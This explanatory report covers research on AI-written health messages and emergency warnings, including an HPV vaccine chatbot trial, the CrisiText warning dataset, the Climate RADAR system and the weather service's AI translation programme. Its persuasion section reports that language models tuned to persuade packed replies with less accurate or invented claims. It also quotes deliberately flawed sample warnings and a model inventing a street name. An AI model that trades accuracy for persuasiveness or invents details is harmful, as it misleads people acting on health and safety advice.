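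The expert guide may explain part of the AI texts' lead on the stool test. The guide summarised official recommendations for patients, while the researchers had set up the AI formats to persuade. The guide was also harder to read, at nearly an eleventh-grade level against about a ninth-grade level for the AI texts. A human writer told to persuade and to write simply might have done as well as the AI. When participants explained what had convinced them about the single message, 34 mentioned motivation or reassurance and 19 said it felt personal or relevant.

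### Vaccinations in ten Chinese schools

The best evidence that a health chatbot changes what people do comes from *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a trial run through ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui province, China. The researchers randomly assigned 180 classes to either two weeks of access to an HPV chatbot or usual care, meaning the local health authorities' existing vaccine promotion. The analysis covers 2,671 parents of girls who were mostly between 12 and 15.

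The trial became well known for a result of 7.1% against 1.8%, the shares of parents whose daughter had either received the vaccine or had an appointment for it by the end of the two weeks. These figures include appointments, so they are not vaccination rates.

| After two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment scheduled | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
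| Either of these | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 635 (49.1%) | 242 (17.6%) |
| Parent willing to vaccinate (before, then after) | 74.3%, then 70.9% | 72.1%, then 68.1% |

Per 1,000 parents, about 53 more in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or made an appointment, and about 12 more had vaccinated them. Hou and colleagues counted appointments because many parents wanted a version of the vaccine that was in short supply, with waits of six months or more, and because families in these areas had to pay for it themselves. The vaccination figures come from official records, but parents reported the appointments themselves, and those who had just spent two weeks with a vaccine chatbot may have felt some pressure to say they had made one. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the records show 17 vaccinations in the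 chatbot group and one in the comparison group. The analysis excludes about a fifth of the parents in each group, who dropped out or gave unusable answers.

The chatbot in the last row of the table increased uptake without making parents more willing to vaccinate or significantly raising their confidence in the vaccine. Sehgal's HPV trial had the opposite result, with higher intentions but no more vaccinations. However, the parents in the two trials were very different. The average intention before the intervention was 28 out of 100 in Sehgal's trial, while nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing. Many of the Chinese parents seem to have needed help with booking the vaccination.

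The chatbot supplied much of that help. It ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database of official information on prices, vaccine types, clinic locations and booking, which public health experts had checked. Parents could choose between an "expert" that gave detailed answers with references and a warmer "nurse". Nearly nine in ten users asked about safety and side effects, but many also asked what the vaccine cost, where it was available and whether their daughter was the right age. The median session lasted under three minutes. Parents who tried the nurse were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book as those who used only the expert. However, parents chose which to use, so those who tried the nurse may already have been more willing to vaccinate.

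Coordinators also sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days as a reminder, while parents in the other group received no such messages. Reminders work without any AI. *Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026) cites a systematic review in which reminders, default appointments and on-site vaccination significantly increased coverage, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their reminders may have raised parents' interest. A third group with the same reminders and a link to a plain page of clinic addresses and prices would have shown how much the conversation added. Without that group, the trial is good evidence for the combination of reminders, checked information and a chatbot, but weak evidence for the chatbot alone.

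Persuasion alone has done little to raise vaccination rates. Sehgal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 88 randomised trials in which providing information and correcting misinformation had no detectable effect on vaccination rates. A personalised message can also tell a parent which nearby clinic has doses in stock. This helps parents who are willing to vaccinate but face a practical obstacle, though it requires live data about the clinic.

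### Is it the writing or the personal fit?

A chatbot's text can differ from a leaflet's in both who wrote it and whether it is tailored to the reader. To separate these effects, researchers would need four texts on the same subject: generic and tailored versions written by people, and generic and tailored versions written by a model. None of the health trials above included all four. The colorectal trial, for instance, had no generic AI message, so the tailored AI message's five-point lead over the expert guide could come from clearer writing, from tailoring to the reader's age and gender, or from both.

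Some evidence suggests that good writing matters even when messages are not personalised. Sehgal and colleagues describe a study in which people rated COVID-19 vaccine messages that GPT-3 wrote without personal data as more effective than comparable social media posts from the CDC. GPT-3 is much weaker than today's models.

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two. For four weeks, 54 people, mostly university students, received a daily message encouraging them to exercise. Each day they first answered a few questions about their mood and stress and briefly described their situation. The message then used one of four techniques: tracking one's own activity, the benefits of exercise, the harms of inactivity, or comparison with other people. The technique was chosen at random on some days, by an LLM on others, and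 on others by a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries out the options and gradually favours those that similar people have rated well. The wording came from either a fixed template or the LLM, and participants rated each message from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.

| Who picked the technique | Who worded the message | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Template | 2.76 |
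| Bandit | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM that also saw earlier messages and ratings | LLM | 3.89 |

People rated messages worded by an LLM about one point out of five higher than templates. Matching the technique to the person added almost nothing, and giving the model the person's history made no significant difference. The researchers think people valued a reply to what they had just written. One participant who got a template after writing a long message complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." This also put the templates at a disadvantage, because asking people how they feel and then ignoring the answer is worse than not asking. The ratings measure whether people liked the messages, not whether they walked further, and 39 of the 93 people who enrolled never took part actively.

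Fitting messages to personality has had mixed results. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and showed them exercise messages that GPT-4o wrote for those moments, some using their personality scores and some not. Using the scores did not improve the ratings of individual messages. Participants who happened to see a larger share of personality-based messages rated what they saw as more personal and appropriate, but other differences between participants could explain this.

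Xu and colleagues found a reason why such matching often fails. They had GPT-4 write adverts for flu vaccination and smartwatches aimed at different personalities, then asked 189 Chinese adults which they preferred. Matching worked for only one of the four combinations of trait and topic, with conscientious people preferring the flu message written for them. GPT-4 had changed the substance of the adverts along with the style. For example, the smartwatch advert for artistic types was about creativity and individuality and barely mentioned what the watch does. When the researchers fixed the core facts in the prompt and let only the style vary, matching effects appeared for several traits and topics.

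Whatever their own personality, participants in the first experiment also tended to favour the flu message written for down-to-earth, traditional people, by close to a full standard deviation. An agency with limited time may do better to find the version most people prefer than to write sixteen versions for sixteen personalities.

The largest test of personalisation comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 LLMs about political issues, and varied whether the model tailored its arguments to each person. Personalisation affected persuasion less than the model's training and instructions did. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), training a model specifically to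 persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made it up to 27% more so. Using a larger model helped only modestly.

Smaller studies are more favourable to personalisation. Sehgal and colleagues mention a debate experiment in which GPT-4, when given basic demographic facts about its opponents, changed more minds than human debaters did. Xu and colleagues mention several experiments in which adverts that matched the reader's personality were more persuasive. The smaller and larger studies conflict less than they seem to, because personal data can help somewhat, particularly when the core facts stay fixed, but a generic message can also use most of what makes an AI message persuasive.

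### More persuasive and less accurate

In the political experiments, the persuasive models filled their replies with specific, checkable claims, and the density of those claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness. The journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

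A plausible reason is that a model has only so many solid facts on an issue. If the instructions reward a reply with ten impressive facts and the model has six, the other four will be shaky or invented, and readers can't easily tell which ones they are.

The AI output in the health trials appears to have been much more accurate. Clinicians reviewed 50 chatbot answers in the HPV trial and 100 AI texts in the colorectal trial and found no errors. In the trial with the CDC brochure, an independent AI model with web access checked all 15,559 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and judged 0.4% of them medically inaccurate. One likely explanation is that the case for HPV vaccination and cancer screening is strong and well documented, so a model can be both persuasive and truthful. These chatbots also had not been trained to be as persuasive as possible.

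Even when reviewers find no errors in 50 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 6%, and for 100 texts it could be 3%. The 50 HPV answers were also an unusual sample, because the researchers drew them from answers that another model had labelled as rich in evidence. At an error rate of 0.4% per claim, if each message contains five claims and errors fall independently, about one message in 50 will contain a false claim, or about 2,000 in a campaign of 100,000 messages.

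The danger grows if an agency selects messages by their results. Suppose a health department has a model write 50 versions of a measles message, sends each to a few thousand parents and keeps the one that leads to the most vaccination bookings. A version that exaggerates the local death rate may well get the most bookings. This could happen without anyone intending to mislead, because the process doesn't check accuracy. Hou's team reduced this risk by tying the chatbot to a checked database, though they did not report in the trial how often its answers departed from the database.

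A message can also mislead by leaving things out. Nan cites research in which openness about a vaccine's possible risks temporarily lowered acceptance but strengthened trust in health authorities, while vague reassurance did not raise acceptance and may have eroded trust. A trial that measures intentions right after reading would favour a message that omits side effects such as a sore arm or fever. It would miss the later loss of trust, when a parent whose child had a fever that night receives the same department's next message and remembers that nobody mentioned fever.

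## Can language models write good emergency warnings?

An emergency manager responding to a chemical leak has minutes to write a warning and often nobody to check it. Help with the writing is therefore more useful to her than to a health department, which can correct an omission in a vaccination message the next day, but she is also less likely to catch a mistake. There is much less evidence on how well language models write emergency warnings than on how well they write health messages, and most of it comes from comparing texts, not from observing how people respond to them.

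### One person on duty

Greenberg and Anderson (2026) report in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* that more than half of local emergency agencies in the US have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Between December 2025 and March 2026 they held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns named public warning as critical for saving lives more often than any other function, and one said that an office unable to warn its citizens correctly "will always fail".

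Bittle reports that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave information out, as most people would in their place. They also have to write the same alert many times, because, as Snair and colleagues describe, staff send alerts across a dozen platforms, including phones, broadcasters and social media, each with its own limits and rules. Many officials have had little practice. FEMA ran 22 webinars on alert writing from 2020, and only about a tenth of the more than 1,200 participants reported having prewritten short alerts. Buying a solution is difficult too. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, describe widespread staff shortages, shrinking funds and extremely costly commercial products.

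A language model can help with part of this work because it can write up one set of facts at five lengths and in two languages within seconds. But when Greenberg and Anderson asked the same officials which functions take the most time and money, none of them named warning. They most often named planning and working out what is happening, and one described filtering "a lot of white noise" for the few facts that matter. If an official spends 20 minutes finding out where a gas cloud is drifting and four minutes writing the warning, a tool that writes instantly shortens the delay by only a sixth.

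### Approved tools and personal accounts

According to Bittle's reporting, most agencies forbid generative AI, but their staff use it anyway. Some of Greenberg and Anderson's participants use a model their organisation has approved, while others, or their staff, use personal accounts. They use LLMs mainly for research, notes, translation, planning and inventing exercise scenarios. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, has a model do research overnight for the plans he writes during the day.

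People who use LLMs unofficially said they enter only public information, because they do not fully understand how LLM companies store what they enter. Managers whose organisations have not approved a model worry that less experienced staff will miss errors in LLM output. A ban without an approved alternative may make this worse, because staff who hide their use of a chatbot can't easily ask a colleague to check its output.

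These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Greenberg and Anderson talked to people willing to attend workshops on AI, and Bittle relied on the judgement of experts. Nobody appears to have counted how many public alerts were written with a model's help.

Participants hoped that AI could draft a first message when conditions reach a set trigger, shorten it, translate it and adapt it to different audiences. One city is building dispatch software that sends notifications automatically once a person has approved them. Bittle counts hundreds of companies selling AI tools to emergency managers. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026), which assessed the market, lists 45 task areas that these products might cover.

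Most of the American emergency managers in the workshops behind *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) remained cautious, citing bias and how hard it is to see how a model reaches its answers. Snair and colleagues observe that such scepticism fades with hands-on use. This may be because the tools are good, or because fluent drafts reassure people whether or not they are right.

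### 400,000 practice warnings

Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *CrisiText*, built the first large collection of warnings for training language models. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected descriptions of crises from FEMA's archive of past alerts and from the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks around the world. This gave them 17,771 crises of 13 types, including 4,412 attacks but only 70 volcanic events.
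2. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, break each description into a chain of short events in time order, about six per crisis. Officials update a warning as things change, so a model needs practice in writing the third message as well as the first.
3. GPT-4o-mini then wrote one good message of up to 300 characters for each event. It followed expert guidelines on tone and FEMA's public advice on what to do.
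4. It also wrote three flawed messages for each event, one with an alarming tone, one with bad advice and one with both.

One chain begins with rain-soaked ground in western Washington. The good message tells residents to watch for updates and avoid unnecessary driving. The message with both flaws opens with "Saturated Ground Chaos!" and suggests soaking up the water around the house with towels. Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) included the instructions for generating such messages in the appendices to an earlier version of *CrisiText*. For the bad advice, they asked the model for suggestions with flaws that would "still sound plausible to a casual reader".

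Two experts in crisis communication read 1,000 of the good messages. They made small edits to 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion", and found wrong advice in five. If that rate holds, about 500 of the 104,454 good messages contain wrong advice, and a model trained on the collection would learn from those too.

### Training or prompting

The team used the collection to compare three ways of generating warnings with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The simplest was prompting, which gives the model instructions, with or without sample messages, and doesn't change the model itself. In fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on thousands of event chains paired with good messages. In preference training, they paired each event with a flawed message as well as a good one. Their method, ORPO, adds a second penalty to the usual one, which grows as the model becomes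 more likely to write the flawed message than the good one.

They then gave new messages two scores from 0 to 1 for their similarity to the good messages in the collection. One score measures word overlap, and the other uses a language model to compare meanings.

| Method | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with guidelines and examples | 0.305 | 0.675 |
| Preference training | 0.394 | 0.740 |
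| Fine-tuning | 0.435 | 0.757 |
| Fine-tuning with FEMA's advice and earlier messages | 0.453 | 0.774 |

Training clearly worked better than prompting. Preference training with flawed messages added no measurable benefit over fine-tuning. When a larger Llama model compared pairs of texts, it chose the preference-trained version about half the time. Fine-tuning also required fewer resources, so the researchers used it from then on. Giving the model the earlier messages in a chain helped more than giving it FEMA's advice, probably because it kept the style consistent across updates.

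Gonella and colleagues illustrate several ways prompting failed with sample outputs. Without guidelines, the messages were short and often incomplete. With guidelines but no examples, they averaged 391 characters, too long for a US phone alert. With examples, the model often wrote about an earlier event in the chain instead of the latest one. The model also invented details. The chain for a bomb attack in France mentioned only the tax office in Aix-en-Provence, but the prompted model placed the office on a street called the Cours Mirabeau. Someone fleeing the attack might choose a route based on that street name.

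Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably keep to a length limit and write about the right event. The methods might therefore rank differently with a newer model. But a county could run a small model on its own computers, without sending anything to an outside company.

### What the scores reward

A score based on word overlap with a reference message can rate a dangerous warning above a safe one. Suppose that in an invented town, Hill Road leads to safety, Bridge Street is under water, and the reference message is "Leave now by Hill Road". The draft "Leave now by Bridge Street" would send people into the flood, but it shares three of its five words with the reference and scores 0.6. The draft "Get out straight away using Hill Road" gives the correct route but shares only two words with the reference and scores 0.33.

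Scores based on meaning recognise different phrasings but still reward resemblance to a reference. A judging model can weigh tone and advice, and the Llama judge agreed with human raters 83% of the time. However, the human raters compared only 30 pairs of messages, most of them about attacks, plus 50 pairs that two experts each judged. The judge received the list of events but no separate instruction to look for invented details. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to analyse factual accuracy.

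The reference messages also have weaknesses. The expert guidelines behind them list five things a complete message should contain, but the instructions to GPT-4o-mini asked for the place, the threat and some advice, and not for the sender. One reference message about a heatwave in six counties of Nebraska and Iowa gives the temperatures and tells people to stay cool, but names neither the counties nor the sender. The fine-tuned model produced a similar text, which said heat was expected "in your area". Some flood survivors in Boulder did not realise that this kind of phrase included them. The model prompted with examples named all six counties, but this would not increase its overlap with the reference, which left them out.

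The guidelines also noted that words conveying seriousness make people feel more urgency, yet the instructions told GPT-4o-mini to avoid words such as "dangerous" and "extreme". The fine-tuned model's warning about the attack in Aix-en-Provence refers only to "an incident", the kind of vagueness that the Warning Lexicon was meant to remove from police alerts. So the fine-tuned models resemble their references most closely, but the references are often incomplete by the standards of warning research.

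### Advice for an unfamiliar hazard

A county will eventually face an emergency that its model was not trained on. To simulate this, Gonella and colleagues trained the model on two of three hazards (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and tested it on the third. They did this with and without FEMA's instructions for each hazard.

The model could describe an unfamiliar hazard fairly well, and the overlap between its descriptions and the references was about 0.51 with or without FEMA's instructions. In the part that told people what to do, the overlap was only 0.25, rising to 0.27 with the instructions. The difference was bigger in the judge's comparisons. The judge preferred the messages written with the instructions in 74% of attack cases, 71% of winter cases and 63% of tornado cases. The instructions probably helped least with tornadoes because the model's original training already included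 tornado advice. In a separate test, the model predicted the text of FEMA's tornado advice more easily than FEMA's advice on the other two hazards.

Officials should therefore give the model the right advice with every request, particularly for rare events such as a release of an unusual chemical. Wrong advice can send people from a safe place to a dangerous one, whereas a wrong description of the hazard may only confuse them. Officials could restrict the model to the checked protective actions in *The Warning Lexicon*, but they would still have to make sure that the chosen action fits the hazard.

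### Climate RADAR

CrisiText leaves personalisation aside, and its messages address everyone at once. Lim (2026), of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, describes a system called Climate RADAR in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*. It gives residents, volunteers and city staff different advice during flash floods and heatwaves.

The system first calculates a risk score for each region at each moment:

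R = αH + βE + γV + δS

H stands for the hazard, E for exposure (the people and property in its way), V for the vulnerability of the people there, and S for signals from social behaviour. The system estimates the four weights, which differ between hazards, from records of past disasters and gives an uncertainty range with each score.

In an invented example, the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A district with a severe flood (H = 0.9), moderate exposure (0.5), many frail residents (0.8) and weak social signals (0.3) scores 0.73. A neighbouring district with the same flood but few frail residents (V = 0.2) scores 0.55, so the first district might get evacuation advice earlier. Because the formula adds its terms, the first district would still score 0.37 with no flood at all, so the threshold at which the system acts matters a great deal. Lim sets thresholds on the principle that missing a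 real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

An LLM then writes the recommendations, which go through four checks:

- A filter blocks text that breaks local rules or appears on a list of forbidden content.
- The system labels each recommendation with its data sources and its uncertainty.
- Automatic tests compare the numbers and places in the text with the risk score and the rules for that hazard.
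- If confidence is low or the text breaks a rule, it goes to a human operator with the evidence attached.

The system also limits the damage a bad message can do. In the first two minutes it notifies at most 20% of the people at risk, and it corrects or withdraws a message within three minutes if the estimated risk falls far enough. An operator must approve citywide sirens and shelter openings, but the system may send targeted notifications without approval when uncertainty and potential harm are both low. The 20% limit makes sense for a heatwave, but in a flash flood that threatens 10,000 people, it would leave 8,000 unwarned for two minutes, while a cell broadcast would reach everyone within seconds.

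Lim tested the system in simulations, in a study with 52 participants and in a pilot with a city government. The main results were:

| Measure | Comparison | Climate RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Took the recommended action | 41.9% | 79.4% |
| Response time | 20.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 58.7 | 41.2 |
| Ease of use (0 to 100) | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 4.41 |

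If these figures applied to real floods, 375 more people out of every 1,000 warned would protect themselves, and they would do so almost nine minutes sooner.

### How far to believe the figures

The first difficulty is that Climate RADAR was compared with something easy to beat, which Lim describes inconsistently. The comparison is a text reading "Flood risk in your area" in one place, generic alerts in another, and in a third, dashboards built with Prometheus and Grafana, tools that engineers use to monitor computer systems. The text about flood risk omits the sender, the time and any advice, so a clear message written by a person might have achieved much of the same improvement. Lim also planned to test versions of the system with one component missing but gives no results for them, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed.

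The number of people behind the action figures is also unclear. The table of results refers to 52 participants, but no whole number of people out of 52 gives 41.9% or 79.4%. According to a note beside the figures, they combine the pilot with the controlled study. Lim does not name the city, date the pilot, say how many residents took part or mention whether a flood or heatwave struck while it ran. It is also unclear how anyone recorded that a participant had acted. In a simulation, "acting" may mean choosing an option on a screen, which is much easier than helping a frail relative out of a building.

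The workload result is more believable. People who received generic alerts had to cross-check dashboards, news and friends. Those who received specific recommendations reported less strain. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people who received fuller alerts were less inclined to search for confirmation.

Lim's results suggest a simpler way to help disadvantaged groups. Only 63% of older participants took the recommended action in time, compared with 78% overall. Simpler terms and pictograms raised the older group's rate to 71%, and step-by-step directions to a shelter raised it to 75%. The rate for recent migrants rose from 66% to 77%. A human designer could make all of these changes without a language model or any knowledge of the individual reader.

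The report has a single author and lacks the detail others would need to check its numbers. Its safeguards are worth borrowing, and its workload result is worth testing in a larger study. The increase from 42% to 79% is too uncertain to help an emergency office decide whether to buy such a system.

### Flagging gaps instead of writing

A tool can also leave the writing to the official and point out what is missing. In *Writing out the Storm*, Jit, Spinney and colleagues (2024) built such a tool from lists of words. They collected 9,181 public weather alerts that Canada's environment ministry issued between June 2020 and December 2021. For each of the five most common types of alert, they chose 105 to 150 words and phrases that signal a hazard, a location, a time, the people affected, the impacts or a recommended action. They included "north" as a location word, for example, but excluded "northerly".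 When they used the lists to label the contents of 50 randomly chosen alerts of each type, the labels were correct at least 90% of the time.

The researchers then interviewed ten emergency managers and risk communicators and showed them a mock-up of a tool that flagged information missing from an alert. The participants agreed that this information mattered and thought the tool could help both beginners and experienced writers. But ten interviews about a mock-up cannot show that the tool would improve alerts, and no one tried it in an emergency.

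A major advantage of a word list is that it cannot invent a shelter. The Canadian alerts are also easy to label because they reuse a lot of text, but a list might not recognise "the water will reach you by supper" as a statement of time, and it cannot detect a wrong street name. A language model could recognise more phrasings while still leaving the writing to the official.

Gonella and colleagues tested a more active assistant by training Llama to rewrite flawed messages. The judge preferred its rewrites to the flawed versions in 94% of comparisons for tone and 85% for advice. But the model saw only the message, not the events behind it, so it could calm the wording and replace bad advice but could not know, for example, that a road had flooded.

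Snair and colleagues give practitioners more recent guidance on building such tools. They write that research on effective warnings too often fails to reach the tools emergency managers use, and that sound software fails when its designers ignore how people behave under stress. They recommend involving researchers and emergency staff from the start.

### What people did after a real AI warning

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured what people did after receiving a real emergency warning that a language model wrote or personalised. Lim's pilot comes closest, but its description doesn't make clear whether any resident faced a real hazard. Fadurudeen used real weather alerts but graded only the model's replies. AI-written notifications have already reached the public, though. In January 2026, an app told residents of Frederick, Colorado, about a downtown fire that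 was actually a training exercise. *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, 2026) describes the error but not how residents reacted.

Two studies from neighbouring fields provide stronger evidence. The school trial in China recorded actual vaccinations after parents used a chatbot, but the parents had two weeks to act and nobody was in immediate danger. The Boulder survey asked people what they had done in a real flood, but the alerts they received contained no AI text or personal advice. Researchers have begun to study AI-personalised disaster alerts, which neither study tested. The Natural Hazards Center's *Enhancing Emergency Alert Systems and Warning Response* lists an exploratory study by Arunima Maitra, Mary Angelica Painter and Amir Behzadan on using LLMs for this purpose.

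A direct test of general against personalised warnings will be hard to run during a flash flood, because nobody can tell who received a cell broadcast and few officials would agree to give half a town the version they expect to work less well. It would be easier during a heatwave, when a city could send two carefully checked texts, one general and one personalised, to randomly chosen halves of its subscriber list and count how many people from each half came to a cooling centre.

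## Can AI reach people whom current alerts miss?

A heatwave trial that relied on a city's subscriber list would leave out residents who never signed up, and subscribers who cannot read English would get little from either text. Real alerts fail many of the same people. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68.8 million people in the US, about one in five, speak a language other than English at home. Most of them also speak English very well, but about 26 million people have a limited ability to understand it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weather Safety* (2026). The census counts anyone who speaks English less than "very well" as having limited English, so some of the 26 million would understand "go to higher ground" without help.

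The National Weather Service sends all its phone alerts in English and Spanish. State and local authorities send the alerts that may contain evacuation orders, but most of the alerts they sent between December 2019 and December 2024 were in English only. Warnings on radio and television are also mostly in English, partly because the weather service has few transmitters that broadcast in other languages.

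In an Associated Press story in The Banner, the researcher Joseph Trujillo-Falcón recalls a Spanish-speaking family caught in Kentucky's 2021 tornado outbreak. The family ignored a phone alert in English because they did not understand it, then quickly took shelter when the same alert arrived in Spanish.

### Why "warning" failed in Spanish

In 1987 a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, where many people spoke only Spanish. Lindell and Perry attribute the failure of the warnings to English-language radio. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* instead reports that the town's one Spanish-language radio station did broadcast the warning, but in a literal translation that failed because "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. In both accounts, Spanish speakers heard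 little that they could act on.

In American forecasts, a tornado "watch" means that a tornado is possible, and a "warning" means that one is happening or about to happen. Spanish has words for a warning in the everyday sense, but none refers specifically to this level of alert. A translator might choose *aviso*, which can also mean a notice on a shop door, or *advertencia*, which also appears on product labels. Neither word conveys that people should get into the basement. "Take shelter now" is much easier to translate, so a message that spells out the danger and the protective action depends less on how "warning" is translated.

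### How the weather service trained its translator

Bilingual forecasters used to translate warnings by hand in addition to forecasting. The San Juan office in Puerto Rico has worked in two languages since the mid-1960s, and volunteers across the weather service began to form translation teams in 2014. In 2021 the service started developing an automatic system. After testing a Google tool, it chose the translation company LILT.

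The developers adapt LILT's general model to weather language by training it on forecasts that people have translated, starting with about 60,000 to 80,000 words. For Spanish, LILT's linguists went through roughly 44,000 sentences from the San Juan office and removed more than 9,000 problems, such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms. They also wrote about 200 artificial sentences typical of daily forecasts, with slots for the day, the temperature and the wind. The initial training takes about three months per language, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

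A glossary also overrides the model's choice of words. San Juan's forecasters traditionally wrote *tronada* for "thunderstorm", but when the team polled bilingual staff from different Spanish-speaking backgrounds, Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise the word. The glossary now uses *tormenta eléctrica* or *tormenta*. The weather service aims for one Spanish that everybody understands rather than a version for each dialect, though pop-up notes on its website show some regional variants.

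Forecasters and professional translators then correct the model's drafts. When a forecaster changes a word, the model revises the rest of the sentence to fit. A second reviewer approves the text, and the system stores each approved sentence and reuses it whenever the same English sentence comes up. Throughout the year, staff continue to correct a selection of texts from different seasons, hazards and regions to keep the model up to date.

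When a forecaster issues a live warning in English, software sends it to the model, and a translation appears on an experimental public website. The translation step takes about a minute. The result combines stored sentences with new machine translation, and nobody has to read it before it is published. The National Weather Service's *About NWS Product Translations* explains that this lets offices without bilingual staff publish in several languages. A translated notice beside each text warns of possible errors and omissions and tells readers to rely on the English version if in doubt, which people who cannot read English can't do.

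### Faster, but how accurate?

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report how long San Juan's forecasters needed for two hurricane texts, first by hand and then with the model's help:

| Text | By hand | With the model, 2022 | With the model, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Weather Outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Public advisory | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |

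The times are approximate, but the saving is clearly large. LILT also scores how closely the model's suggested words match the forecaster's corrections. That score rose from an estimated 65% before the adaptation to 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023.

The university's announcement cites "accuracy scores above 95%", which could easily mislead. LILT does not calculate this score for fully automatic translations, so the figure applies to drafts that forecasters were correcting, not to warnings published straight to the website. Hurricane advisories also repeat many sentences from one day to the next, so a model that translates them well may still mistranslate an unusual flood statement.

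The weather service used standard measures from computational linguistics to evaluate the automatic translations. BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in a translation also occur in a reference text. ChrF makes the same comparison with short runs of characters, so a word with a different ending still gets partial credit. COMET uses a trained neural model to compare meanings.

Nobody has a human translation of a warning that went out a minute ago, so the weather service uses back translation. A separate model without the weather training translates the text back into English, and software compares the result with the original. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues show what happened to the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook":

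| Language | Back in English | BLEU | ChrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" | 6.6 | 29.6 | 0.72 |
| French | "Tropical weather forecast" | 0 | 38.7 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark for a good translation | | above 50 | above 50 | above 0.7 |

The Spanish translation was identical to the human one, yet BLEU and ChrF rated it as bad. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge that a three-word phrase is an unfair test for BLEU, and the weather service now relies mainly on BLEU and COMET together. A low score can still come from a poor translation, a poor translation back into English or harmless rewording, and a person has to check which. A message can also score well despite giving the wrong time or street, as with the scores used for CrisiText.

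The paper gives no overall scores for the automatic warnings. Website visitors can rate each translation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and reviewers correct the ones that people dislike, but the team has left analysing those ratings for later. Readers are also unlikely to notice if the model drops a sentence, because the rest may still read fluently.

Other companies' software can garble a correct translation. In 2024 the National Hurricane Center, part of the weather service, posted about Hurricane Beryl on Facebook in correct Spanish. Facebook's automatic translator then translated *marejada ciclónica* (storm surge) as "cyclonic dizziness" for English-speaking readers.

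### A lapsed contract and an audit

The first public translations appeared in 2023 for the areas around San Juan, Miami, New York City and Pago Pago in American Samoa. By the time of GAO's January 2026 report, 36 of the 122 local forecast offices and the National Hurricane Center were taking part, with translations in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, a later conference poster by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026), instead gives 31 offices and up to 12 languages. The Hurricane Center has officially published AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season.

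The whole service stopped for several weeks in April 2025 because the contract with LILT had run out. MeriTalk attributes the delay in renewing it to a new rule requiring a department-level review of contracts over $100,000. PBS News' *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* describes severe weather threatening large parts of the country during one week of the pause. According to Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025), the government reinstated the contract on 24 April and expected the translations back by 28 April.

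Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that annual funding fell from about $1 million to $600,000 under the new contract. That is a little over two cents for each person with limited English. The weather service could not start on new languages before April 2026 and could do little to improve the existing models. It requested no money for the project in the 2026 budget because it was waiting for guidance on President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language.

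GAO found that the weather service had set no measurable goals for the project, had not documented the staff and money it needed, and had no up-to-date long-term plan. It recommended a new plan with measurable goals and an account of the staff and money needed. The weather service's parent agency agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The auditors did not question the use of AI. Officials in two regional offices told them that nothing else could deliver translations in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive.

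GAO also reported that the translations were hard to find because they were missing from the main weather service website and the local forecast pages. People had to go to a separate site and work through several menus. Those who receive an alert they can't read also have to know that the site exists, so it is more useful for a hurricane three days away than for a tornado.

### Why phone alerts use fixed templates

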